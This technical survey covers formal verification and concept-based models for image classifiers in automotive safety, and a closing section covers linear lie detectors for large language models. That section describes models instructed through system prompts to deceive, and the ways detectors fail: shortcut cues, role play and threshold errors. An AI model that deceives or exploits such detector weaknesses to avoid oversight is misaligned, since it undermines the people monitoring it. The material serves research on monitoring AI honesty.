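To prove a rule, a program translates both networks into formulas. Each neuron becomes a variable, with a constraint that describes how it depends on the layer before. For a ReLU neuron $v$ with inputs $X_u$ and weights $w_{uv}$, the constraint is

$$X_v = \max\Big(0, \sum_u w_{uv} X_u\Big).$$

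The program adds the condition and the opposite of the requirement, then looks for values that satisfy everything. If there are none, the rule holds. Xie and colleagues implemented this by extending Marabou, an existing verifier.

The verifier has to handle two whole networks, starting from the pixels, so the experiments used very small ones, with at most three hidden layers of 35 neurons each. The networks classified handwritten digits and ten kinds of German traffic sign, and the sign images measured only 16 by 16 pixels. Each of the 2,200 verification tasks had a 30-minute limit.

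| Rule | Traffic signs | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| If the specification network detects a class, the main network outputs that class | Proved in all cases | Counterexamples, one task undecided |
| If the input resembles the training data, the main network is confident in its answer | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |
| Two networks give nearly the same outputs | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |

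The proofs for traffic signs set no limits on the input, so they cover even images of pure noise. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution made such proofs possible. But the rule would also hold if a specification network never detected its sign, and the researchers give no accuracy figures that would exclude this.

The experiments were more informative about counterexamples. The researchers used an autoencoder to restrict the search to realistic digits. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input and usually does so poorly for unfamiliar images, so they applied the confidence rule only to images that it reproduced closely. The counterexamples they show for this rule are recognisable as digits. Without the restriction, they could not find any counterexamples that looked like digits.

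### Concepts described in words

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, took their concepts from CLIP, whose vectors for images and sentences each contain 512 numbers. They designed a language for rules, Con_spec, with two basic statements:

- The network assigns image $x$ to class $c$.
- One concept is stronger than another in image $x$.

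Engineers can combine these comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", as in "if the output is truck, wheels are stronger than ears". To say that a concept is present, an engineer requires it to be stronger than every concept on a chosen list, usually concepts that don't belong in the image. Comparing concepts avoids having to choose a threshold for each one.

For each concept, the researchers wrote dozens of captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", and averaged the vectors that CLIP produced for them. A concept's strength in an image is the cosine similarity between this average and the image's vector.

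The network they checked was ResNet18, which sorts images into ten classes such as truck, car and plane with 96.7 percent accuracy. Its last layer also receives 512 activations, but these don't correspond one by one to CLIP's numbers. The researchers therefore fitted an affine map, which multiplies ResNet18's activations $w$ by a matrix $M$ and adds a vector $d$:

$$z = Mw + d.$$

They chose $M$ and $d$ to bring $z$ as close as possible to CLIP's vector for the same image. On test images, the map accounted for about 79 percent of the variation in CLIP's vectors (R² = 0.786).

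The rest may be information that ResNet18 lost or that the map failed to transfer. In one case, ResNet18 misclassified a plane as a ship. CLIP classified the image correctly, but classified the mapped activations as a ship. That was a correct reading of ResNet18's activations if they no longer contained the information that the object was a plane. Otherwise, the map was at fault. The R² value does not show which explanation is correct.

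### Validating the comparisons

The RIVAL10 image collection has labels for 18 attributes. Mangal and colleagues counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70 percent of the class's training images showed it. Trucks had six relevant attributes (wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text) and 12 irrelevant ones, which gave 72 comparisons such as "wheels stronger than wings". The ten classes together gave 522 comparisons.

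The researchers then measured how often each comparison held on test images of the class. For trucks, the rates were consistently high except for comparisons with "text", and results for the other classes were similar. The pattern was the same whether the vectors came directly from CLIP or from ResNet18 through the map. For the proofs, the researchers kept only comparisons that held on more than 95 percent of the training images.

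This validation would not expose a shortcut, because a "wheels" vector that represented vehicles in general would still be stronger than "ears" or "wings" in almost every picture of a truck. An engineer could test for this by using the attribute labels to compare trucks with visible wheels to trucks with hidden wheels.

### From cosine similarity to a linear program

As in the work of Cheng and colleagues, the proof starts from the activations and covers only the last part of the network. In ResNet18, that part is a single linear layer, so the network outputs "truck" when nine linear inequalities hold, one for each of the other classes.

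Cosine similarity is not linear, because it divides by the length of $z$. But when two concepts are compared on the same image, this length appears on both sides and cancels. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the vectors for "wheels" and "ears", then "wheels stronger than ears" means

$$z \cdot \left(\frac{q_1}{\|q_1\|} - \frac{q_2}{\|q_2\|}\right) > 0.$$

Since $z = Mw + d$, this is a linear inequality in $w$. The task is the same as in the truck example, with 512 activations instead of two. A solver searched for the largest violation in each region and took at most a few seconds per rule.

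### Why the rules held only in small regions

Mangal and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the region for a class:

| How they set the limits for each activation | Result for trucks and cars |
|---|---|
| From all images that the network assigned to the class | Largest violations |
| From the correctly classified images only | Smaller violations |
| From groups of images with similar activation patterns (11 groups for trucks, 10 for cars) | Smaller still, with different rules holding in different groups |

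No rule was violated in two of the truck groups and one of the car groups. But in these groups, the lower limit equaled the upper limit for each of the 512 activations, so the region contained a single input. A proof for such a region shows no more than a test on one image. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions.

They also checked CLIP itself. For each class, they took the average image vector and let each number in it vary by 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations. The solver found a counterexample in every case. The largest violations grew from about 0.3 in the smallest regions to about 6 in the largest. The calculation leaves out the length of $z$, so these values are not differences in cosine similarity, which can't exceed 2. They are more useful for comparing regions than for judging how serious a violation is.

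The number of dimensions helps explain why even small regions failed. Suppose 512 activations vary independently, and each typically changes the difference between two concepts by one unit. In real images, high and low values largely cancel, so the difference typically varies by about $\sqrt{512}$, or 23 units. The solver can move every activation a quarter of a standard deviation in the harmful direction at once, which shifts the difference by 128 units, more than five times its typical variation.

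A counterexample of this kind therefore doesn't show that the network breaks the rule on a real image. To find out, an engineer would have to search for an image that produces similar activations, for example with the gradient method used for falsification.

The groups with similar activation patterns came from a method that its developers have since turned into a tool, described in *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025). The tool learns a decision tree from a layer's activations and extracts rules of the form "if these neurons are above or below these values, the output is 5". On a digit classifier, one rule for the digit 5 applied to 78 percent of the relevant test images and was right every time it applied. The rules refer to neurons, so someone still has to work out what they mean in human terms.

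Prophecy can then try to prove a rule with Marabou. It starts with a region that contains all the training examples the rule covers. If the proof fails or takes too long, Prophecy fixes the layer's activations to those of one example, and if necessary fixes the input as well. The last step always succeeds because only one input is left. An assessor who reads that a rule has been "proved" should therefore ask which region the proof covers.

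### Regions with a human meaning

Another option is to describe the region with quantities that people understand, such as the distance to another car. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes benchmarks that do this. One uses an image generator that draws road scenes with a vehicle at a chosen distance and passes them to a second network. The verifier covers a range of distances, along with a few numbers that control the rest of the scene. Of 21 tasks, the best tools proved 8 and found counterexamples for 12. Such a proof covers only scenes that the generator can draw, so its value depends on how realistic and varied those scenes are.

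Another benchmark covers small camera movements in front of indoor objects. The best tools proved the required property in 93 of 100 tasks and found counterexamples in 6. But the examples in the benchmark's description, movements of a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of 0.00025 degrees, are far smaller than the shaking of a camera on a moving car.

Fewer dimensions don't guarantee a successful proof either. In one sentence-classification benchmark, each vector has only 30 numbers, and each region is a box around the vectors of a sentence and its rewordings. The developers had trained the networks to resist changes within such boxes. The best tools settled all 1,080 tasks, but the property held in only 418.

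### What is proved and what is assumed

In all these studies, the verifier proves a statement about numbers. To get from there to "the network does not steer left when the road bends right", an engineer needs further assumptions:

| Assumption | How it can fail | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector responds to the named concept | "Wheels" responds to any vehicle | Labelled images that separate the concept from what usually accompanies it |
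| The region contains the activations that occur in operation | A new road or unusual weather produces other values | New test images and a runtime monitor |
| The map preserves what the network encodes | It loses a concept or adds one | Labelled images, and a second detector trained directly on the network |

A characterizer attached directly to the network, like the one Cheng and colleagues used, needs no map, so the proof does not need the third assumption. In a concept bottleneck model, a proof can start from the concept outputs, but it still depends on what those outputs mean.

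Only the second assumption is easy to monitor on the road, since checking the other two requires labels. Even this monitor can raise too many alarms to be practical if the region has many dimensions. Suppose the limits come from 2,000 images. A new image from the same source then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling outside the recorded range of a given activation. With 512 activations that vary independently, about 40 percent of new images would trigger an alarm by falling outside at least one range. With 20 activations and 10,000 images, the figure would be about 0.4 percent. Real activations are partly correlated, which lowers these rates, but an engineer should measure the alarm rate before relying on a conditional proof. Widening the limits reduces alarms but makes the rule harder to prove.

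### How large a network verifiers can handle

The annual VNN-COMP competition is the best guide to what verifiers can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams took part and that the main track had 16 benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks with 3,373 tasks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the tasks, proving that the rule held in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the image benchmarks.

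| Network | Tasks | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier, 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet classifiers with 100 classes, 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Simplified YOLOv2 object detector, images of 52 by 52 pixels | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers, 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
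| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly binary weights, 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters does not reliably predict difficulty. VGG-16 has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the transformers, yet the winner settled all the VGG-16 tasks. Difficulty also depends on the type of network and the size of the region. Some VGG-16 tasks allow changes to only one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values.

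Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks. The competition accepts a reported proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, and none did. However, ACT came tenth overall, and the organisers counted ten of its results on other benchmarks as incorrect.

These image tasks concern small changes to pixels, not concepts. In principle, a concept rule need not be much harder to verify, because a linear detector adds only one output to the network. A verifier that can handle small pixel changes on VGG-16 could probably handle a rule such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign" on the same images. The limbs rule would be harder to verify, because it needs a detector at every cell of the grid and applies to object detectors such as Mask R-CNN, which are far more complex than the simplified YOLOv2. Even for the simplified YOLOv2, the benchmark checks only the raw outputs,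 and requires that at least one predicted rectangle still identifies the object.

Xie and colleagues had to modify Marabou to accept rules that involve several networks. VNN-LIB 2.0, the format introduced for the 2026 competition, supports such rules directly, so an engineer can now state a rule with a separate specification network in a standard format. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could handle most of the benchmarks in the new format. However, the verifier still has to deal with the combined size of the networks.

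### Whether to trust the verifier

Verifiers are complex programs and can contain errors. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the organisers counted one incorrect result from the winner and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A false proof is harder to notice, because someone has to find a violation that the verifier missed. One benchmark tests for false proofs by hiding counterexamples that ordinary searches rarely find. For a more thorough check, the verifier can write out its proof so that a simpler program can check each step. Researchers are working on such verifiers, for example in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). VNN-COMP does not yet require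 these proofs, but its organisers have made them a long-term goal.

A correct proof can also fail to hold for the network as it runs in the car. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and different processors may round differently. The competition's rules allow the outputs to deviate by up to 0.0001 when checking counterexamples. Errors of that size would not break the rule in the truck example, which holds by a margin of 0.06, but they could break a rule that holds by only 0.00001. An engineer should therefore report the margin with the proof and check that the margin is larger than any rounding error the car's hardware could introduce.

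## Using a model built from concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, unlike a network with attached detectors, the decision passes through the concepts. The first part, $g$, predicts them from the image, and the second part, $f$, chooses the output from those predictions alone:

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

A person who disagrees with a predicted concept can change its value and see how the output responds.

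*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) compares three ways of training the two parts. Each training image $x$ comes with its true concepts $c$ and true output $y$. The losses $L_C$ and $L_Y$ measure errors in the predicted concepts and the predicted output.

Independent training fits each part to the true labels, without reference to the other part:

$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum L_C(g(x), c), \qquad \hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum L_Y(f(c), y)$$

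Sequential training fits $g$ in the same way, then fits $f$ to the concepts that $g$ predicts:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum L_Y(f(\hat{g}(x)), y)$$

Joint training fits both parts at once:

$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum \big[L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda L_C(g(x), c)\big]$$

With independent training, $f$ learns from the true concept values, but in operation it receives $g$'s predictions, which can be wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) links this mismatch to lower accuracy. Sequential training removes the mismatch. Joint training also lets errors in the output change how $g$ predicts the concepts. In joint training, $\lambda$ sets how much weight is given to predicting the concepts correctly, and at $\lambda = 0$ the model is an ordinary network.

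Koh and colleagues tested the schemes on knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. For the X-rays, the error is the root mean square error of the predicted severity grade.

| Training | X-ray grade error | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
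| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3%, with attached linear detectors |

The bottleneck didn't raise the error on the X-rays, but it did on the birds. It also predicted the bird concepts much more accurately than detectors attached to the ordinary network. However, the researchers had labelled concepts by species. If most crows in the collection had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings, even in photographs that didn't show them. A model can score well on such labels by recognising the species first.

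### What an engineer can check

If $f$ receives only zeros and ones, it has a finite number of possible inputs. Three concepts, "red", "octagonal" and "STOP symbol", give eight combinations. An engineer can run $f$ on all eight and check whether it ever outputs "stop sign" when "octagonal" is zero. If it never does, the engineer has proved the rule for $f$ without choosing an input region or finding limits for the activations.

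The number of combinations doubles with each concept, so 43 concepts give about 8.8 trillion. Most make no sense for a traffic sign, which can't be both round and triangular, for example. If $f$ is a small network, the verifiers described earlier can often cover all the combinations without trying each one.

An engineer can even write $f$ by hand. If $f$ is the formula "report a person if there is an arm or a leg", it always satisfies the limbs rule. But $f$ receives only the concepts that $g$ detects, so if $g$ misses the leg, the car may still miss the pedestrian. The first part, $g$, is still an ordinary image network with millions of parameters, and engineers can only test it on images or verify it in small regions.

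### A traffic-sign classifier for a safety argument

Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, built a bottleneck model for a system that recognises motorway construction zones. When the system detects a roadwork sign, it asks the driver to take over, so a missed sign is the dangerous error.

They described the 43 classes of German traffic sign with 43 concepts in five groups: main colour, border colour, shape, number and symbol. A roadwork sign, for example, is white and triangular with a red border and a construction symbol. They trained the model sequentially and rounded each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to $f$, a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units. For comparison, they trained a plain network with the same architecture as $g$. The table shows averages over 50 runs.

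| Measure | Bottleneck model | Plain network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.34% | 99.06% |
| Precision | 96.70% | 98.66% |
| Recall | 95.72% | 98.63% |
| F1 | 95.98% | 98.58% |

The bottleneck model made almost three times as many errors as the plain network. Its recall for roadwork signs was about two percentage points lower on average, though the best of the 50 models missed only one sign. For that sign, $g$ detected the white triangle and the red border but not the construction symbol. The concepts it detected exactly describe a yield sign, which is what $f$ reported. The plain network would not have provided such an explanation for its error.

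The researchers also used the concepts to refine their requirements. They turned "Roadwork signs shall be detected" into a minimum recall and precision for the class, plus a minimum recall on roadwork signs for each of the four concepts. They did not say how high these minimums should be.

To see whether the outputs followed from the concepts, they sorted the 12,630 test images:

| | All concepts correct | At least one concept wrong |
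|---|---|---|
| Sign correct | 12,288 | 57 |
| Sign wrong | 0 | 285 |

The zero is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from very few distinct cases. Every image of a class has the same list of concepts, so the 12,288 images gave $f$ at most 43 different inputs, which an engineer could have checked without any images. In the 57 images in the top right, $f$ recovered from an error. For one of them, the model wrongly detected a red border on a sign that ends an 80 km/h limit, but $f$ still identified the sign from the other concepts.

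The researchers propose judging the severity of an error by its Hamming distance, the number of concepts the model got wrong. A blurred ice warning that the model took for "keep right" had a distance of 7. The distance helps find badly degraded images, but it doesn't measure danger. The missed roadwork sign, the most serious error for this system, had a distance of only 1.

They also suggest constraints that a monitor could check on the road. Each sign must have exactly one main colour and one shape, at most one border colour, and at most three numbers and three symbols. These constraints would catch a priority sign for which the model found neither colour nor shape. But the missed roadwork sign satisfies all of them, because they have to allow signs with no symbol, such as a yield sign. The ice warning also satisfies them, because its predicted concepts fully describe a "keep right" sign.

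The constraints also help in proving properties of $f$. Suppose the 43 concepts are four main colours, two border colours, four shapes, eight digits and 25 symbols, as in a closely related study discussed below. The constraints then leave about 11.7 million combinations, few enough for a computer to check $f$ on every one, though Costa de Araujo and colleagues did not do so.

They related their results to four claims in a safety argument:

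| Claim | What the concepts added | Evidence in the study |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is sufficient | A description of each sign | Each sign has its own set of concepts |
| The design suits the task | A readable layer between image and output | Errors were traceable to concepts, but more frequent |
| The model meets its requirements | A recall requirement for each concept | No pass mark and no recall figures for single concepts |
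| The system handles faults in operation | Constraints on the concepts | One error caught, no overall detection rate |

The study therefore supports the first claim best. Even for that claim, the concept labels came from the sign's class, so an image is labelled as showing the construction symbol even if a branch covers it. The first part could satisfy the four concept requirements by recognising the whole sign and listing its properties. Testing it on artificial signs that combine properties in unusual ways, like the blue, diamond-shaped stop sign that Dankworth and colleagues used, would show whether it does this.

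### One network for each concept

In *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models*, Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues (2024) divided the first part further by training a separate network for each concept on the same traffic signs. They then combined the networks' outputs with a simple classifier.

Before training anything, they counted how many concepts separate each pair of signs. The yield sign differed from most triangular warning signs by only one concept, so missing a single symbol could turn a warning into "yield", as happened with the roadwork sign. They therefore split "triangular" into "pointing up" and "pointing down", which raised the difference from one concept to three. When they added random errors to the true concept labels, the yield sign was much less prone to confusion than before the split.

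However, this change would not have helped with the roadwork sign. With binary concepts, an upward triangle without a symbol is equally close to 14 warning signs. The model could identify the sign as a warning but not determine which one, so the system would need a rule for that case.

The best and simplest way to combine the concepts was to choose the sign whose list of concepts was closest to the predicted values. This method needed no training. It reached 97.66 percent accuracy with values between 0 and 1, and 96.01 percent after rounding them.

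The main advantage of separate networks is that engineers can repair one without affecting the others. Heidemann and colleagues retrained four weak networks with images from African, Arabic and Belgian collections. Accuracy rose from 84 to 89 percent for "arrow bottom left" and from 91 to 96 percent for the attention symbol. The whole model's accuracy rose only from 97.66 to 97.83 percent, but the other 40 networks did not change, so their test results remained valid. The drawback is that the car has to run 44 networks on each sign.

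### How a concept score can carry the answer

Rounding the concepts lowers accuracy because scores between 0 and 1 can carry more information than the concept's name suggests. This is called leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, illustrate it with a task in which the output is "yes" if at least one of two concepts is present. Suppose the concepts are "leg" and "arm", the output is "person", and $g$ has learned these scores:

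| Image shows | Score for "leg" | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | No person |
| Only an arm | 0.4 | Person |
| Only a leg | 0.9 | Person |
| Both | 0.9 | Person |

With a threshold of 0.5, the "leg" output is always correct, so a test of concept accuracy would find no errors. But the "leg" score also indicates whether there is an arm. The second part of the model can therefore report a person whenever "leg" exceeds 0.25, without using the "arm" output.

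Suppose an image shows only an arm, and a reviewer corrects the "leg" score from 0.4 to its true value, 0. The output changes to "no person", although the correction was right and the arm is still there. Similarly, a proof that covers $f$ only on zeros and ones may not hold in operation, where $f$ receives scores such as 0.4.

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. For concept $i$, their concepts-task leakage score is

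$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0, \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

where $I(\hat{c}_i, y)$ is what the predicted score reveals about the output, $I(c_i, y)$ is what the true concept reveals, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the output. If the four cases above are equally common, the true value of "leg" removes 38 percent of the uncertainty about "person" and the score removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.62. A second measure, interconcept leakage, compares how much two predicted concepts reveal about each other with how much the true ones do.

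In one experiment, two models identified the concepts and outputs in pictures of simple shapes with 100.0 percent accuracy. The researchers then replaced the predicted concept scores with the true zeros and ones. One model did as well as a second part trained on true concepts, while the other scored 67 percentage points lower, a difference that had not shown up in ordinary test results. Across eight data sets, the concepts-task score had a correlation of between 0.49 and 0.84 with this kind of loss, so it is a useful but imperfect warning.

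Joint training with a small $\lambda$ increases leakage, because training then gives more weight to correct outputs than to clean concepts. Raising $\lambda$ reduces leakage but did not eliminate it in experiments. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that sequential training can leak too, even though $g$ never learns from the output. Missing concepts also make leakage more likely. If a sign model had no concept for the construction symbol, it could only recognise roadwork signs by encoding that information in the scores for other concepts.

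Some designs give the second part information that bypasses the concepts, which *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts as another route for leakage. A low leakage score doesn't rule out such a bypass. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and the one with almost no measured leakage (0.002, against 0.052 for a standard bottleneck) predicted the output from the image instead of from the concepts.

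Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found an extreme case in models that take their concepts from vision-language models. In many of these, both parts after the image encoder are linear, so together they are equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix. With enough concepts, the second part can undo the first and classify the image as if the concepts weren't there. Such models sorted photographs into 100 classes with over 85 percent accuracy when their "concepts" were random strings of letters, and also when they were terms from Roman law. Adding a non-linear step made accuracy depend on the choice of concepts. The researchers recommend also testing every model with irrelevant concepts, which an assessor could easily request.

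The most thorough remedy for leakage is to train the parts independently and round the concept values. Parisini and colleagues treat such models as free of leakage by definition, and the models' leakage scores were close to zero. Rounding also makes exhaustive checks of $f$ valid in operation, which justifies some loss of accuracy in a safety application.

### Whether the name fits the evidence

Even without leakage, the "octagonal" score may respond to something other than octagons. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) covered the regions of a bird photograph that were relevant to certain concepts. Several of those concepts' scores rose instead of falling, and the model still named the right species.

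One proposal is to measure how a network organises the channels behind its concepts. One score is high if channels that behave alike favour the same concept, and a second is high if the channels relevant to a concept lie in one group. An additional training term encourages both properties. On the bird collection, it raised the combined score from 0.50 to 0.62 while concept accuracy stayed at about 91 percent.

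They also blacked out the backgrounds in a collection of animal photographs. The standard bottleneck model's accuracy fell from 75 to 45 percent, while the accuracy of the model with the extra training term fell from 76 to 54 percent. Some of the decline may come from the unfamiliar look of the altered images, and each figure comes from a single training run. Still, the improvement from the extra term is large enough to make background tests worthwhile for bottleneck models, as they are for attached detectors.

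The organisation scores are weaker evidence because they rest on correlations with concept labels. A group of channels that consistently responds to water could score well for "webbed feet". *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ties each concept to a specific part of a medical image, so a person can check directly where the model found it. The paper reports accuracy comparable to that of standard bottleneck models.

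### The Neural Concept Verifier

In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026) have the second part of the model classify each image from a few concepts chosen for that image. A pretrained model first scores a large set of concepts. A network called Merlin then selects a subset, typically 32 concepts, and a second network, Arthur, either predicts the class from that subset or gives no answer.

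With only these two networks, Merlin could select "Tuesday" for every truck, and Arthur could learn to answer "truck" whenever it received "Tuesday". Arthur's answers would be correct, but the selected concepts would be worthless as explanations. To discourage this, a third network, Morgana, selects concepts during training that are likely to mislead Arthur. If "Tuesday" always made Arthur answer "truck", Morgana could select it for a car. Arthur therefore does better by relying on concepts that are hard to misuse in this way.

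The researchers report two measures. With $S$ for Merlin's selection, $\hat{S}$ for Morgana's and $A$ for Arthur's answer,

$$\text{completeness} = P[A(S) = y], \qquad \text{soundness} = P[A(\hat{S}) \in \{y, \text{no answer}\}].$$

Completeness is ordinary accuracy with Merlin's help. Soundness is how often Morgana fails to make the network give a wrong answer. Both measures are needed because a network that never answers has perfect soundness but zero completeness. The table compares percentages for the method, a non-linear bottleneck model and an ordinary image network.

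| Images | Completeness | Soundness | Bottleneck accuracy | Ordinary network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 83.3 | 99.99 | 79.3 | 81.5 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 67.0 | 99.9 | 69.0 | 76.0 |
| COCOLogic, photographs with logical class rules | 75.4 | 97.9 | 70.1 | 65.8 |
| CLEVR-Hans3, artificial scenes | 98.9 | 100 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| CLEVR-Hans7, artificial scenes | 97.9 | 100 | 97.8 | 98.7 |

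On the photographs, the method and the bottleneck model received differently processed concept scores, which may explain some of the difference in their results. In a separate test, the training scenes contained a misleading shortcut. When one percent of the training scenes were free of the shortcut, the method scored 97.1 percent on clean scenes from CLEVR-Hans3, and the bottleneck model scored 94.8. Without any clean training examples, the method did slightly worse than the bottleneck model (94.2 against 95.0), so the game between the networks does not remove shortcuts by itself.

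"Verifiable" here is a much weaker claim than a proof that a rule holds. A soundness of 100 percent means that one trained adversary failed on the test images. Another adversary might find a misleading subset that the first one missed. The theory behind the method gives a lower bound on how much Merlin's selection reveals about the class, but the bound depends on two quantities that nobody can generally estimate from data. Turan and colleagues therefore use it as motivation and do not calculate it in their experiments. The method also assumes that the concepts are named correctly.

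### Whether people make better decisions with concepts

A readable layer is useful to a human operator only if it improves their decisions. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested whether it does with 705 participants. One group classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and another sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Each participant judged ten items, and the model was right on eight of them.

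| Support | Emails, accuracy | Sparrows, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that the participant could change | 83% | 83% |

The model alone would have scored 80 percent, so people with concepts did only slightly better. Overall, the differences between seeing concepts and seeing only the answer were too small to be statistically significant. But concepts did help with emails that the model got wrong, where participants who saw fixed concepts were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for those who saw only the answer.

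About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. In the sparrow task, those who changed concepts reached 86 percent accuracy, significantly more than the 79 percent among participants given only the answer, though they may just have been more motivated. Participants changed 33 percent of the wrong sparrow concepts and 5 percent of the right ones. The researchers conclude that concepts help most when people find the task difficult and can easily see whether each concept is present.

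These conditions could hold for a radiologist, or for an engineer who reviews recorded failures. But a driver has no time to correct the concept "construction symbol" for a passing sign, and a display with 43 concepts would take far more attention to read than one with six.

### Choosing between a bottleneck and attached detectors

Labelling concepts takes little work for traffic signs, because someone can describe each of the 43 classes once and a program can copy the description to every image in that class. With pedestrians, the visible body parts differ from image to image, so people would have to label arms and legs throughout the training data, whereas an attached detector may need only a few dozen labelled images. Costa de Araujo and colleagues also expect pedestrian concepts to be much harder to define.

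Newer methods avoid labelling by finding the concepts automatically. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) select a small set of patterns from a network's activations, name them afterwards, and advise that a person check the names. But such a method selects what helps the classifier, so it may leave out a concept that a safety requirement depends on. Huang and colleagues instead cut the number of concept labels. With a tenth of them, their model kept 92 percent of its accuracy on birds, while the standard bottleneck kept only 16 percent. They did not measure leakage in this test, and weak concept supervision is known to cause it, so the retained accuracy could partly come from information that the concept names don't cover.

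New requirements also take more work with a bottleneck model. For each new concept, a standard bottleneck model needs new labels and retraining, while a modular one needs another network and a revised second part.

A bottleneck is therefore most attractive where a few visible properties define each class, as with traffic signs. Engineers can then round the concept values, check the second part exhaustively, and focus testing on the first. They still need to test each concept on images that separate it from the concepts it usually appears with, as they would for an attached detector. They also have to decide whether making errors easier to understand justifies accepting more of them. For the construction-zone system, a plain network that misses fewer roadwork signs may be the safer choice, with a separate concept model beside it to flag disagreements.

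## Concept detectors in the assessment of large language models

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a list of activations for each token in every layer. A concept detector can apply the same formula to these activations as a detector for "leg" does. But safety requirements for language models usually concern abstract concepts, such as "this statement is false", "this request is harmful" or "this is a test".

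A detector for whether a model represents a sentence as false is harder to check than a detector for harmful requests. People can label a request as harmful by comparing it with a written policy. But they can't tell from a false sentence whether the model represents it as false or has learned something wrong, so they have to infer the label from what the model does elsewhere.

### A rule against lying

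Take the requirement that the model does not assert what it represents as false. For each statement $s$ in a reply, the rule is

$$\text{Asserts}(s) \rightarrow \neg\,\text{RepresentedAsFalse}(s)$$

A language model can be required not to assert anything that its activations represent as false. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia follows this rule if it has learned that Sydney is the capital. The rule doesn't cover misleading omissions, and "assert" has to exclude lines that the model writes for a character in a story. A person or a second language model can usually judge from the text whether the model is asserting something, but checking whether the model represents the statement as false requires a concept detector.

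*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes one way to label the training data. The model receives instructions before the conversation, called the system prompt, either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A user then asks whether a statement is true or false. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judges correctly, which excludes honest mistakes.

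Every lie in such data follows an instruction to deceive, so a detector could score well just by recognising the instruction. To rule this out, the engineer needs replies in which the model told the truth despite the instruction, and lies it told for other reasons. The study therefore also tests its detectors on kinds of lie absent from their training data.

The test data should also include fiction and role play, to measure false alarms. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) applies eight published detectors to replies in which the model plays characters who contradict the facts, and reports failures. All eight detectors are linear and differ mainly in their training examples. One was trained on bare factual statements and can perform poorly in conversations, where an assessor would need it.

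### How well lie detectors work

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained linear detectors on pairs of prompts that contrasted honesty with dishonesty. They reported that the detectors caught at least 96 percent of deceptive replies while flagging 1 percent of honest ones. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2 percent.

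If one reply in a thousand is a lie, only about 7 percent of the replies flagged by a detector with the corrected rates are lies. Someone investigating a few suspicious conversations could still use the detector, but it would be a poor basis for automatically blocking replies.

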